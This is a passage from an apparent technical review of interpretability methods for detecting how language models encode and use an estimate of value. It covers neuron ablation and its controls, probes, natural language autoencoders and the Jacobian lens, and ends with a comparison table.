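The damage is far greater than anything in the SAE studies, but it may have little to do with value. Some numbers in the residual stream are much larger than the rest, and setting them to zero can disrupt a model whatever they represent. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their value neurons may overlap with these. The random control doesn't rule this out, because a random 1% will usually miss the few largest numbers. A better control would remove neurons with similarly large activations that don't predict success.

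Removing the value neurons in layer 2 hurt reasoning but hardly affected factual questions. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on one set of maths problems, while one factual test rose by 3.6 points and another fell by 3.0. Reasoning may depend on an estimate of value, or maths accuracy may have fallen more because errors accumulate over a long solution. If the ablation ruined 0.3% of tokens, it would spoil about 59% of 300-token solutions but only 3% of 10-token answers. Comparing tasks with answers of similar length would help separate the two explanations.

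The study also compared value neurons with simpler predictors of success. Before the model began its answer, the neurons had an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for a linear probe, 0.62 for the length of the question and 0.48 for the output score, which was the model's confidence in the first token of its answer. The output score did no better than chance here, although it had worked well for judging logical arguments.

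Xu and colleagues found a second set of neurons that track changes in the chance of success from one paragraph of reasoning to the next, a prediction error similar to the one Demircan and colleagues found with SAEs. Researchers can therefore find this kind of quantity in raw neurons without an SAE, although they need labels from the start. To show that the model uses its estimate of value, they could raise or lower the estimate by a realistic amount and see whether the model checks its work more or gives up sooner. A drop in accuracy alone wouldn't be enough, because general damage to the model could also cause it.

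### Tools from 2026

Anthropic introduced two methods in 2026 that describe activations in words. For the first, the natural language autoencoder, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to turn an activation into a written explanation and another copy to rebuild the activation from that explanation. The explanations preserve only 60–80% of the variance and sometimes contain false details.

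Researchers can also use an explanation to change what the model writes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the explanation of its activation mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the poem with "mouse" or "house".

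In the alchemy game, someone could read the explanation of the activation at "human" and see whether it mentions how many things humans combine with. A mention wouldn't prove much by itself, because the model that writes the explanation could add this fact from its training even if the activation contains only the word. A fairer test would be to delete the sentence that mentions it and measure whether the reconstruction gets worse. A written explanation is also likely to be too vague to distinguish an empowerment of 40 from one of 50.

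The second tool is the Jacobian lens, from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It measures which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer l, it calculates

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

The matrix J_l measures how much a small change to the activation h at token t changes the final layer's activation at token t′, averaged over 1,000 prompts and over t′ from t onward. Multiplying an activation by J_l and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers can also swap the amounts of two words in an activation and leave the rest unchanged.

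The lens suits questions about when a model chooses. At the final token, researchers could follow the scores of "human" and "alien" through the layers, then swap the two and see whether the model's choice changes. The lens suits empowerment less well, because it has one direction per token and no token means "leads to 83 new elements". Its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, which is where Pan and colleagues found the peaks for uncertainty and choice in the 70B model. It also detects information that tends to affect the model's words, so it could miss a quantity that the model encodes but never uses.

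An experiment in *J-Space* shows why "used" has to refer to a particular task. Editing Claude's representation of Spanish changed its answer to a question about a passage, but Claude could still continue the passage in good Spanish. The model seems to use the same fact in two ways, and the edit affected only one of them.

Both tools are new, and outside researchers have only begun to test them. *J-Lens* reports a failed attempt to replicate the lens on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model than Claude. Researchers who want to try the lens on the alchemy game can start with *jspace-lenses*, which provides a ready-made one for Llama 3.1 8B.

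### Choosing a method

| Method | What it can show about encoding | What it can show about use | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output scores | Whether the quantity reaches the logits | Whether the scores follow the quantity, though a correlated quantity could be the cause | No training |
| Linear probe | Whether a weighted sum recovers the quantity | Nothing alone; removing or shifting its direction tests use | Labels and a little computing |
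| Raw neurons | Whether a few numbers are enough to recover it | Whether the model needs them, if the controls match their size | A probe to choose the neurons |
| SAE | Whether a latent or small group tracks it; also suggests features nobody labelled | Whether changing latents shifts choices more than changing latents from a frozen SAE | About 12 GPU-hours per SAE for Korznikov and colleagues, plus controls and repeat runs |
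| Natural language autoencoder | Suggestions in words, which may be false | Whether an edited explanation changes the choice | Training two language models, unless a released version exists |
| Jacobian lens | Which words an activation favours | Whether exchanging two words changes the choice | Calculations on 1,000 prompts, with no labels |
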